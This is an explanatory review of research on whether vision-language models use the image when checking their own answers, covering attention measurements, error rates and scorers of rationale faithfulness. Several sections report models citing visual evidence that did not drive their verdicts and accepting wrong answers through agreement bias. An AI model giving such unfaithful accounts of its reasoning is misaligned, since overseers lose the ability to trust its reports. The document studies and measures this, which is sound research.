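# Do vision-language models look at the image when they check their own answers?

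## What a self-check on an image is and what grounding it would mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to read charts, describe photographs, solve geometry problems from a diagram and answer questions about medical scans. One way to catch some of their mistakes is to have the model check its own answer, which is called self-verification. This requires no second model, labelled data or human reader, so many developers now use it to filter answers, and some use the results as a training signal.

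The value of a self-check depends on whether the model used the image or only judged how plausible the answer sounded, and the verdict alone does not show which. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, and much of it involves medical images. Researchers need access to a model's parameters to measure what happens inside the network or to swap the image halfway through an answer.

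### From pixels to an answer

A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of four people, 896 pixels on each side, and ask, "How many people are there?" Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba, processes the photograph and question with a vision encoder, a small network called the merger, and a language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The merger combines every two-by-two block of vectors into one image token, a vector in the format that the language model uses for words. Each image token covers 32 by 32 pixels (*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, 2026), so a picture of this size becomes 784 tokens (*VTCBench*, 2025). Google's Gemma 4 works similarly but uses larger blocks of 48 by 48 pixels, after a resizing step that the *Gemma 4 Technical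 Report* (2026) describes.

The third component is a language model. The image tokens enter its context, the sequence it works on, just as word tokens do. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains this for the preceding Qwen generation. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it combines information from all earlier image and text tokens, giving each position a weight. Researchers call these weights attention. The model never receives a list of people. A person 200 pixels wide and 500 tall spreads over about a hundred tokens, and the model has to compute the number four from tokens like these.

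A person who looks at a picture again can move closer or notice what the first glance missed, but a VLM that returns to the same picture has the same image tokens as before, and only the weight its current computation gives them can change.

### How the check runs

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-verification in six open-weight models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using five sets of medical questions. In the first call, the model acts as generator. It receives the image and the question, with an instruction to look at the image carefully and answer concisely. Suppose that, for the photograph above, it answers "five". This answer becomes the candidate and stays fixed from then on. In a second call, with a fresh context, the same model acts as verifier. It receives the image, the question and the candidate, and must return a verdict (correct or incorrect),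 a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief justification.

"The same model" here means the same parameters. The verifier has no access to the first call, including the reasoning that led to "five", and the prompt does not identify the source of that answer. But the verifier receives the same image tokens, because the encoder computes the same vectors from the same pixels. If the encoder represents a coat on a chair as something like a fifth person, it does so in both calls.

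The generator's prompt includes an instruction to look at the image carefully, but the verifier's prompt does not. A difference in results between the two roles could therefore come from the prompt wording, the task, or both.

After all verdicts were in, Jin and colleagues used a separate text-only judge to determine whether each candidate was right. The judge compared the candidate with the dataset's reference answer, without access to the image or the verdict. An expert who relabelled 100 answers agreed with the judge on 98.

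Self-checks also come in two other forms. In best-of-N selection, the model produces several answers and then picks one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, put all the candidates into one prompt and asked the model which answered the question better. This verdict is relative, so a model that picks "five" over "six" has not necessarily judged either answer correct. An in-line self-check happens within the model's reasoning, when it writes something like "let me check the figure again", the phrase that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to test in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*. The check shares a context with the reasoning it should examine, which already includes a long argument for "five". A result about one form may not apply to the others.

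### Why checking looked easier than answering

Solving the equation x³ + x = 30 takes a method or some trial and error. Checking that x = 3 works takes one line, 27 + 3 = 30, and the checker doesn't need to know how anyone found it. Many puzzles and search problems are also easier to check than to solve. If this held for AI models in general, a model that often fails to produce the right answer might still recognise one.

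Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this hope into a quantity and measured it on text-only language models. A generator f writes many answers to each question, 128 in their experiments. A verifier g scores them, and the experimenter keeps the ones with good scores. If J(f) is the average accuracy of all the answers and J(f | g) the average accuracy after this filtering, then

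gap(f, g) = J(f | g) − J(f).

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. A positive gap means the verdicts carried information that the first answers had not used.

The gap depended heavily on the task and the model. On school mathematics, most medium and large models showed a positive gap, while the weakest, including Llama-2 7B, showed none with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, gained anything, even though checking a filled grid is far simpler than filling it. Filtering raised that model's accuracy from about 9% to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2%, and its own verdicts did not help. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or not, so asking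 about it again adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give a reason to qualify that last point. They taught open-weight language models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact as true before they could produce it. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' result, probably partly because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mainly supplied plausible wrong answers from outside, while Song and colleagues used the model's own, which it already rated as likely. The models and measures also differed. Self-verification is always the harder case, because the model is checking answers it might have given itself.

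Checking an answer about a photograph seems to have no equivalent of substituting x = 3 into an equation. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) describes counting as picking out the separate objects and enumerating them. To check the answer "five", the verifier has to find the people, distinguish them from the coat, count them, and compare the result with five, which is the generator's whole task plus a comparison. Jin and colleagues conclude more generally that a generator and a verifier with the same visual limits may well fail together.

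The argument against easy checking does not cover every question about a picture. Answering "What breed is this dog?" partly requires recalling a name. The candidate answer "borzoi" supplies that name, and recognizing it may well be easier than recalling it. A candidate such as "a fracture in the left wrist" can also narrow the search by indicating which part of the X-ray matters. The argument is strongest for counts and measurements, where the candidate is a value that gives no hint of how to obtain it.

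### Four meanings of "grounded"

It is natural to require that the check be grounded in the image. "Grounded" can refer to at least four different properties, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. For example, the verifier might have the photograph of four people and the candidate answer "five".

The weakest property is that the verifier's text *mentions* the image, as in "The picture shows five people around a table, so the answer is correct." A model can write such a sentence without receiving an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases, and the descriptions read like those of real images. Even when a model does receive an image, the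 output alone cannot show whether the answer used it, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out. *Mirage Probes* therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing.

A second property is that the verifier's computation *uses* the image tokens. A verifier might attend strongly to the region with the four people and the coat, yet its verdict could still be "correct" whatever that region contained. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a close parallel. When asked to count the circles in an altered Audi logo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five but answered "4", the number in the real logo. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of disconnect in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Their deeper layers attended mostly to the part of the image that held the evidence, even when the answer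 was wrong.

Image information can also be lost after it enters the network. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a VLM on synthetic images with at most 49 objects. A simple readout from the image vectors recovered the right count up to 120, but the model's written answers went wrong from 50 onwards. These experiments concern generators, but a self-verifier is the same network in another role. The finding that verifiers attend less to the image than generators do is therefore evidence about how verifiers use the image, but it cannot by itself settle whether their verdicts are any good.

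Third, the verdict may *respond* to the image. If we replace the photograph with one of an empty beach and the verifier now rejects "five", the image tokens must have made a difference, since nothing else changed. But the verifier may be reacting only to the general impression of a small group around a table, in which case it will accept "five" for four, five or six people. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that coarse and fine sensitivity can differ widely when models answer questions. After models were trained to decline when the image could not support an answer, they stopped making up answers to blank images, and their remaining failures were concentrated on wrong images of the same kind as the right one. An experiment that swaps images therefore tests little if the new image is very different from the original.

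The fourth and strictest property is that the verdict *separates right candidates from wrong ones because of what the image shows*. A verifier with this property rejects "five" for the photograph of four people. If someone edits a fifth person into the picture and changes nothing else, it accepts "five" and rejects "four". Only this kind of check is fully grounded, because its verdict depends on the image content that determines whether the candidate is right.

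The definition includes the words "because of what the image shows" because a verifier can give correct verdicts without using the image. For example, a verifier with no access to a photo of a dog will nearly always be right about whether the dog has four legs or seven. In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat the frontier VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

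The last three properties nest. A verdict that tracks the deciding content must respond to the image, and a verdict that responds to the image must use the image tokens, provided the verdict didn't change only because of the randomness with which models often choose their words. Mention is separate from these three. A verifier may be grounded even if it prints only the word "incorrect", and may not be grounded even if it describes the table, the coat and five people who aren't in the image.

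### Counting the errors

Measuring how well a verifier separates right candidate answers from wrong ones requires two error rates, one for each kind. In an invented example, a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the verifier judges all 100 answers.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Candidate wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |

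The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, here 28 out of 40, or 70%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Research papers usually call these the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). "Positive" then means that the verifier accepted the answer, which is confusing in medicine, where a positive finding normally means disease.

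Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected, here (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60%. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores 50%. Plain accuracy has no such fixed baseline because it also depends on how often the generator is right. It is 66% in the table, but it would rise to 84% if the same verifier, with the same two error rates, checked a generator that got 90 of 100 questions right. Accepting everything would then score 90%.

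Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Jin and colleagues consider false acceptance the more serious error because it endorses a false medical finding, whereas a false rejection only withholds approval from a true one. On medical images, they measured false acceptance rates close to the 70% in the table. A verifier with a high false acceptance rate and a low false rejection rate shows agreement bias, a tendency to accept what it is shown whether or not it is right.

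These rates don't show what causes an error. A balanced accuracy of 60% on counting questions could come from a verifier that counts people badly, or from one that ignores the photograph and relies on which numbers are common in group pictures. Telling them apart requires changing the number of people in the picture and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly.

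## How much verifiers and generators attend to the image

In the first version of *Verification Mirage* (May 2026), Jin and colleagues ran a model as both generator and verifier on the same picture and measured how much the image contributed to each computation. The image contributed less when the model judged an answer than when it produced one. They proposed that the model is a "lazy verifier" that does less visual work when it checks an answer and relies more on the text. But the two roles also have prompts and outputs of different lengths, which could produce much of the difference.

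### The VeriMap comparison

Jin and colleagues built the VeriMap framework to audit self-verification. Both versions of the paper cover six open-weight models, five medical datasets and seven question types. In the revised version, from 20 November 2026, three of the models are general-purpose (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three are medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). The datasets are VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MedXpert-QA.

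The question types are modality recognition (is this a CT or an MRI scan?), anatomical identification, disease classification, spatial reasoning, quantitative measurement, causal reasoning and differential diagnosis (choosing between diseases that could explain the same findings). For the revised version, three language models sorted 5,338 questions into these types from the wording alone, and at least two agreed on 91.4% of them. A human annotator with medical training agreed with the final label on 24 of 25 sampled questions.

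The attention comparison in the May version pairs a model's run as generator with its run as verifier on the same image and question, so a difference in attention between the roles can't come from one role having had easier images.

Jin and colleagues compared the runs on two proxies, the image saliency fraction and the mean gradient activation. The names suggest that the first is the share of a total importance score that falls on the image, and that the second is an average of gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly. The appendix gives no formula for either, so it is unclear which layers enter the calculation and whether the measures cover the whole output or only the word that decides it.

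The generator had higher values on both proxies, by 0.027 for saliency and 0.020 for gradients. The gap appeared in all seven question types and was wider for spatial and quantitative questions, though the appendix has no separate figures for each type. The results cover five models rather than six and are pooled, so they don't show how much the gap varied between models.

Jin and colleagues say in their introduction that the effect is especially strong on false acceptances, but they give no figures. This would be the most useful result, because it would connect low attention to wrong verdicts.

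### How a small gap can have a large effect size

A gap of 0.027 sounds tiny, yet its effect size, Cohen's d, is 2.33, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation s, the typical spread of the readings around their average:

d = (generator average − verifier average) / s.

A saliency gap of 0.027 and a d of 2.33 imply a standard deviation of about 0.012. The readings varied so little that even a small gap separated the roles almost completely. If the readings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen generator reading would exceed a randomly chosen verifier reading about 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gradients, d was 0.60, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.033, and the generator reading would be higher about 66% of the time.

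So d measures how reliably the two roles differ, not how much visual information the verifier loses. A kitchen scale that always reads 3 grams too high would have a very large d when compared with an accurate one, even though the error is small.

The value of d also depends on what counts as one reading. Suppose the saliency of single questions has a standard deviation of 0.116. The gap of 0.027 then gives a d of 0.23. If each reading is an average over 100 independent questions, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of ten and d rises to 2.3, even though the model hasn't changed.

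### What longer prompts and outputs do

The attention weights at each step add up to one, so any text added to the prompt can take weight away from the image. The verifier's prompt adds a lot of text: the candidate, the instruction to judge it, and a template for the reply.

Based on the wording in the revised appendix, the fixed part of the prompt is roughly 25 tokens for the generator and 70 for the verifier. Both prompts also include a 15-token question, and the verifier's includes a 5-token candidate answer, so the text totals about 40 tokens for the generator and 90 for the verifier. The table combines these with the 784 image tokens that Qwen3-VL computes for the photograph of four people. The weights are invented and are the same in both roles.

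| | Generator | Verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 784 | 784 | |
| Text tokens | 40 | 90 | |
| Image share, all tokens weighted equally | 95.1% | 89.7% | 5.4 points |
| Image share, each text token weighted 20 times as much as an image token | 49.5% | 30.3% | 19.2 points |

If the saliency fraction is a share of this kind, the reported gap of 2.7 percentage points is smaller than the gap that prompt length alone produces in either row. In this simple model, prompt length alone produces a gap above 2.7 points for any text weight between about half and 370 times that of an image token. The measured gap would then be compatible even with a verifier that gives image tokens *more* weight relative to text than the generator does.

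In practice, language models often put a large, fairly fixed weight on the first token, which would make the dilution smaller. If the saliency fraction is something else, such as the portion of the picture above some threshold, the arithmetic doesn't apply.

The wider gap on spatial and quantitative questions may come from the longer prompt rather than a lazy verifier, even though the added text is about the same for every question type. The same added text can lower the image's share of attention by a different number of points depending on where that share starts. Going from 40 to 90 text tokens would cut an image share of 20% to 10%, and one of 40% to about 23%. Questions about positions and counts probably draw more attention to the image when the model answers them. If so, they will also show a wider gap when the prompt gets longer.

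The outputs also differ. The generator gives a short answer, perhaps one word, while the verifier fills in a template. Suppose the image gradient is 0.30 at the word that states the answer or verdict, but 0.05 at template words like "Verdict" and "Confidence", which the model can write without the image. The average gradient is then 0.30 for a one-word answer and about 0.06 for a verdict made up of one deciding word and 19 template tokens.

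Confidence can have a similar effect if the gradient is taken of a probability. For a choice between two words, this gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen word. That factor is about 21 times smaller at 99% than at 70%, so a verifier that is very confident in its verdict could have a low gradient even if its confidence comes from the image.

A fairer test would give both roles the same image, question, candidate answer and template, and change only a final instruction to answer or to judge. It would measure attention to the image at the word that decides the outcome. It would also ask both roles, or neither, to look at the image carefully, since currently only the generator's prompt does so.

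### A control prompt with added text

*Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and Yu, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a verification instruction from that of extra text. The researchers gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight model, 500 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The model received each question alone, preceded by a verification prompt, or preceded by a "neutral" prompt. The verification prompt told it to check in its mind whether it could see the object. The researchers recorded the attention at the last position before the answer began.

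With the verification prompt, the share of attention on the image fell in 29 of the 32 layers. The drops ranged from 0.002 in a later layer to 0.171 in one of the earliest. The instruction text received between 38% and 60% of all attention in the first 16 layers. The drop in image attention is in the same direction as the gap in VeriMap, but added text would also produce such a drop.

Huang and colleagues don't report the share of attention on the image under the neutral prompt, which could have settled this. They compare the neutral and verification prompts on entropy, which is higher when attention spreads over more tokens. In the middle layers, the neutral prompt lowered entropy by roughly 17% to 23% compared with no prompt, while the verification prompt left it nearly unchanged. The wording of a prompt therefore affects attention beyond the effect of adding text. But entropy doesn't show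 whether the attention spread over the image or the instructions.

Another problem is that Huang and colleagues' neutral prompt also tells the model to be careful, so they compared two versions of that instruction. The neutral prompt has about 60 words, compared with 43 in the verification prompt, and tells the model to describe only what is actually visible, leave out anything uncertain, and not infer objects from prior knowledge. Irrelevant text of the same length would have been a better control. None of the prompts included a candidate answer, so the results are about a generator that has been told to check, and they apply to verifiers only by analogy.

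The change in accuracy is perhaps more informative than the change in attention. The attention measurements used only part of the easiest question set. On the full set of 2,910 questions, the verification prompt corrected 88 wrong answers and made 89 right ones wrong, so accuracy stayed almost the same with a lower share of attention on the image. On the hardest set, with 3,000 questions, the prompt corrected 198 answers and made 92 wrong, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. If the share of attention on the image also fell there, accuracy improved while it fell. The model became more cautious, answering "yes" less often by 5 to 9 points across the sets, which helped where it had been claiming to see too many objects.

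### Does attention separate right answers from wrong ones?

Lower attention to the image could explain poor judgments by verifiers only if attention tracks the quality of the result. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on three open-weight generators, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Many users of attention maps expect an answer to be trustworthy if the model focused tightly on the relevant part of the image, and suspect if its attention was scattered.

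The researchers turned each map into two numbers. For one, they took the patches that together held the top 30% of attention and counted the separate clusters these formed. The other was the entropy of attention over the image. They then correlated both with whether the answer was right, on 3,090 samples that included 1,000 counting questions and 1,000 questions about spatial relations. The correlations were 0.001 and −0.012, where zero means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero. (In the conference abstract, Mann and colleagues give a total of more than 50,000 samples, but these two correlations come from the 3,090.)

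More elaborate summaries of attention did only a little better. A classifier trained on 11 attention features predicted whether an answer was right with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to chance. A larger network that received LLaVA's attention map from every layer reached an AUROC of 0.725, meaning it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time. So attention does contain some information about correctness, but a person couldn't see it by looking at a heatmap.

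Attention is still relevant to the answer. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The models needed the information in those patches, though they could still misinterpret it.

Mann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of three baseball players. The model's attention formed three separate clusters, but the model answered "four" with a probability of 92%. They conclude that the vision encoder correctly identified three regions and that the error arose in the step to language. That may be right, though three clusters of attention don't prove that the network represented three people. Like the altered Audi logo, the example shows that a model can give a confident wrong count even when its attention map is tidy.

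Conversely, attention was scattered in 22% of the correct cases, often because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. For a verifier, too, the right amount and pattern of attention depend on the question.

Mann and colleagues studied only generators, and they looked at the shape of attention rather than its total amount, so their results don't contradict the gap that Jin and colleagues measured. But the results do weaken the case for judging reliability from attention measurements.

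Measuring the verdict's direct attention to the image can also miss image information that reaches the verdict through the text. If the image comes before the text in the prompt, the question and candidate tokens can collect information from it, and the verdict can then draw on those tokens. For example, the word "five" in a candidate answer might take in information about the people in the picture before the model starts its verdict. The measurement would count the verdict's attention to "five" as attention to text.

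It also matters which layers are measured, because an average over all of them would mix different stages of attention. In LLaVA, Mann and colleagues found that attention over the image sharpened in the second layer, changed little for the next 28, and spread out again at the end.

### Attention that returns late

Even if the lazy-verifier hypothesis is true, low attention to the image need not be a fixed limit of these models. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflect to Inform* that models have a latent ability to check the image late in an answer but use it unreliably. They studied in-line self-checks, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

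In the original model, attention to the image faded as the output grew longer. Longer text would again account for part of this decline. If every token had equal weight, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cut the image share in the generator example above from 95% to 43%. But Lv and colleagues also trained the model to write a marked reflection block, in which it goes back to the image for missing evidence, and attention to the image rose sharply inside that block. Longer text can't explain this rise, because the context contains even more text by then. They report that suitable prompts could sometimes produce a similar return to the image without any training, which is why they call the capacity latent.

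The evidence for this consists of heatmaps. In one example, the model at first fails to find a dustpan and gets its colour wrong. During reflection, its attention moves to the dustpan and it corrects the answer. Lv and colleagues don't count how often the model corrects an error after its attention returns to the image, or how often the error remains.

The trained model's accuracy on V\*-Bench, which tests small details in high-resolution images, rose from 76.4% to 83.8%. However, the training also rewarded correct answers directly, so we can't credit the gain to the returning attention alone. A better way to test whether a late check uses the image is to change what the check has to find, as Shi and colleagues do when they swap the picture just as the model re-examines it.

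### The revised explanation

The November version of *Verification Mirage* gives a different explanation for why verifiers accept wrong answers, and drops the saliency and gradient comparison from its appendix. Jin and colleagues now change the verifier's input and check whether its verdicts improve, rather than measuring how much it attends to the image. For example, replacing the image with a similar one changed some verdicts, so the verifiers did not ignore the image.

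Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test of the idea that verifiers don't look in the right place. They used 194 model-question pairs from SLAKE, a dataset with boxes around the relevant parts of its images, and either marked the relevant region or cropped the image to it. Marking lowered acceptance of wrong candidates by 7.6 percentage points, but it also lowered acceptance of correct ones by 6.4 points. The separation between the two improved by only 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.0 to 11.0). Cropping lowered acceptance of correct candidates more than of wrong ones, perhaps because it also removes the surroundings that show where something is. The pairs come from only 42 images, so the test can't rule out a moderate benefit from marking, but it does count against the view that showing the verifier where to look would be enough.

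If verification failed mainly because the model did less visual work as verifier, having it generate an answer again should fix many of the errors. Jin and colleagues also tested this, using 1,503 wrong candidates. They hid each candidate and had the model answer the question again from the image. The new answer was correct in 8.3% of cases, and in 75.7% it repeated the original error or was compatible with it. This is unsurprising, since both attempts share the same visual limits, but it is a serious problem for the lazy-verifier hypothesis. Even a verifier that used the image as much as the generator did would have got most of these cases wrong. Doing less visual work could still explain some of the other errors, where the model can answer correctly but doesn't use that ability when it checks.

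Two existing methods for strengthening the visual signal did not raise average balanced accuracy either. Jin and colleagues now conclude that the verifier needs an observation that distinguishes the candidate from its alternatives. They tested this with questions about whether a marked structure lay to the left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. Giving the verifiers the coordinate that settled the question improved their verdicts, but giving them a correct coordinate on the other axis did not.

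This explanation could be true even if verifiers attend to the image less than generators do. It places the difficulty after the verifier has found where to look. For example, a box drawn around a group of people would show the verifier where they are, but the verifier would still have to work out how many there are.

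## What verifiers write about the image

A verifier usually gives a reason with its verdict. Researchers can easily collect these reasons, even from closed models, because doing so requires no access to the model's parameters. Several groups have built scorers that measure how such text relates to the image. The scorers are fairly good at showing whether a description of the image is true, but much worse at showing whether the model's conclusion depended on it. Nearly all the text they have scored comes from models answering questions rather than checking answers.

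### Checking each claim against the image

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) measured an explanation's visual fidelity by checking each of its visual claims against the image. GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes/no questions, where "yes" confirms that a detail is in the image, and then answered them from the image. Visual fidelity is the share of "yes" answers.

In one example, a model answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon. It explained that there was a clock on a building and that the shadows suggested the sun was at its peak. The claim about the shadows was false, and the explanation scored 0.50 for visual fidelity. The explanation also left out the time on the clock, which would have given the answer, but visual fidelity doesn't penalise omissions.

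Some of these explanations are close to what a verifier writes. On two of the three datasets, the model gave an answer, then was shown that answer and asked to explain it. Its prompt therefore contained a candidate answer, as a verifier's does, but the model was asked to justify it rather than judge it.

The study covered LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. On average, explanations of right answers scored only 0.106 higher than explanations of wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer can come with a mostly true description. He and colleagues therefore added a second score for how well the explanation rules out other answers. Multiplying the two scores raised the difference to 0.161.

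To validate the scorer, three experts checked 210 of the yes/no questions. They judged that 95.2% of the questions matched the explanation and image, and that 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers were correct. Agreement on whole explanations was weaker. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 and 0.49 between the score and two experts, compared with 0.68 between the experts. Part of the reason may be that the 210 questions came from 100 explanations, or about two per explanation, so one wrong check can move the score by half.

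In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to reasoning about videos and navigation. They scored each step by the share of its claims that object detectors and other vision tools could confirm, so a step with one false claim out of three gets 0.67. Two annotators agreed with the automatic labels on 86% of 120 steps (kappa 0.79). Random reasoning gives a baseline score of about 18%, because some guesses about a scene will be true by luck.

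### Spatial claims

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, built a scorer for spatial claims. A model extracts four kinds of claim from each reasoning step: that an object is present or absent, its position in the image, where it is relative to another object, and which of two objects is closer to the camera. "The lamp is to the right front of the vase" becomes two claims, one about left and right and one about depth. An object detector draws boxes around the lamp and the vase, and the scorer compares their centres. A separate program estimates depth. The scorer marks each claim as supported, contradicted or, if the measurements are too unreliable, inconclusive.

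Human annotators checked 291 claims from 100 responses. The scorer had labelled 94.85% of them correctly, but this figure mostly reflects the easy cases. In related samples, people found that the image supported 82% to 91% of the claims they could decide, so a scorer that marked every claim as supported would also look accurate. The scorer was weakest on contradicted claims, and the validation included very few of them. Its F1 score on these claims, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was only 58.82 out of 100 in each of the two datasets. Given the number of claims, this works out at five contradictions found and seven misses or false alarms per dataset.

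InternVL3.5-8B answered questions about everyday scenes more accurately when the spatial claims in its reasoning were true. Its final answer was right 51% of the time when the image supported every spatial claim, and 34% of the time when the image contradicted at least one. Still, about half the answers were wrong even when the image supported every claim.

The scorer has no category for counts or measurements, so it could check that a person is to the left of a table, but not that there are five people.

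### Did the image matter to the conclusion?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, asked whether the conclusion in a model's stated reasoning depended on the image. The models received an image and a description of an action, and rated how morally acceptable the action was from 1 to 5. In one case, a person accepts an opened bottle of water from a stranger. This sounds risky from the text alone, but the image shows someone visibly overheated and a concerned older adult. The task resembles verification because the model judges text that already suggests a verdict without the image.

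People rated the same cases and recorded whether they had relied on the text, the image or both. GPT-4o then read each model's rationale and gave it one of five labels:

- **Text-grounded:** the conclusion follows from the description of the action, even if the rationale also describes the image.
- **Image-grounded:** the conclusion follows from what the image shows.
- **Both:** the conclusion needs the text and the image together.
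- **Ungrounded:** the rationale contains only general moral statements.
- **Hallucinated-visual:** the conclusion rests on something that isn't in the image.

GPT-4o had to consider whether the conclusion would plausibly change without the image when it labeled each rationale. Human annotators agreed with its label on 71.5% of 200 rationales (kappa 0.61). Agreement was similar for two newer scorers, GPT-5.2 (74.0%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (72.5%). Most disagreements were between the labels "image-grounded" and "both". On the simpler question of whether the image mattered at all, the two newer scorers agreed with the annotators about 84% of the time.

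Park and colleagues tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three closed ones. In cases where people had relied on the image, alone or with the text, 54% to 79% of the models' rationales were text-grounded or ungrounded. Only 0.1% to 5.7% of rationales contained invented visual evidence. So the usual problem was that a model described the image and then drew its conclusion from the text. A scorer that only checks whether descriptions are true would miss this.

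The results don't support a ranking of models. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of text-grounded or ungrounded rationales, at 79%, and LLaVA-OneVision had one of the lowest, at 55%. On a separate set of 500 cases, Claude's rate was 55% and LLaVA-OneVision's was 77%.

The researchers also tested the labels by removing the evidence that a rationale relied on. When they replaced the image with a grey patch, the rating changed by at least one point for 31% to 44% of the image-grounded rationales. Removing the action description changed 49% to 66% of the ratings with text-grounded rationales. This comparison favours the text, because without the description there is no action to judge. Still, most ratings with an image-grounded rationale stayed the same without the image, so even a rationale that passes this scorer is weak evidence that the model needed the image.

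### Visual claims and unchanged answers

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, combined what a model writes with what it does when the image changes. Their Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (HVRR) is the share of all responses that meet two conditions:

HVRR = P(the reasoning makes a new visual claim, and the answer stays the same with a different image).

A new visual claim contains observational words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" and adds something that wasn't in the question. The different image is a random one from the same dataset.

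The study tested the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two further-trained versions of it on 400 medical questions. Both versions were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text-only questions and the other on questions with images. The last column below comes from the study's figures for how often the answer changed.

| Version | Responses with a visual claim | HVRR | Same answer, among responses with a visual claim | Same answer, among all responses |
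|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 38% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Trained on text | 74% | 40% | 53.4% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 70% | 43% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

Among responses with visual claims, the share is 53% to 61%. The abstract's figure of 38% to 43% has a different denominator, which is easy to miss because the figure comes right after the share of responses with visual claims.

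The last two columns, probably the most informative, show that answers were about as likely to stay the same when the reasoning contained a visual claim as they were overall. In these models, then, a visual claim did not indicate that the answer depended on the image.

The word "hallucinated" is too strong, though, because HVRR doesn't check whether the claims are true. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Suppose a model always relies on the image and answers "yes" to half of all yes/no questions. Its answers for two unrelated images will match half the time. If it makes visual claims in 70% of its responses, its HVRR will be 35%, not far below the measured values.

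Coincidence is a weaker explanation on PMC-VQA, where questions have four options and random answers would match about 25% of the time. The original model kept its answer in 40% of the responses with a visual claim. But a model that used the right image might still choose the most plausible option when the replacement shows the wrong organ. Zafar and colleagues describe a manual audit of 50 wrong answers per model that could have helped distinguish these cases, but they don't report its results.

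A more precise test would edit the part of the image that the text mentions. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, did this for 120 questions about photographs. They extracted the visual concepts from each explanation, edited those concepts in the image, and checked whether the answer and explanation changed. They found substantial gaps between what the models cited and what affected their answers. Even this test can be ambiguous. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that if a model acting as a judge gives the same verdict after an edit, it may have ignored the image or failed to perceive the edit.

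### How to compare the two roles fairly

No published study seems to have scored texts that the same model wrote as both generator and verifier. Jin and colleagues had their verifiers justify each verdict, but compared verifiers with generators only by measuring attention and gradients. The direct evidence that verifiers use the image less than generators therefore comes from those internal measurements.

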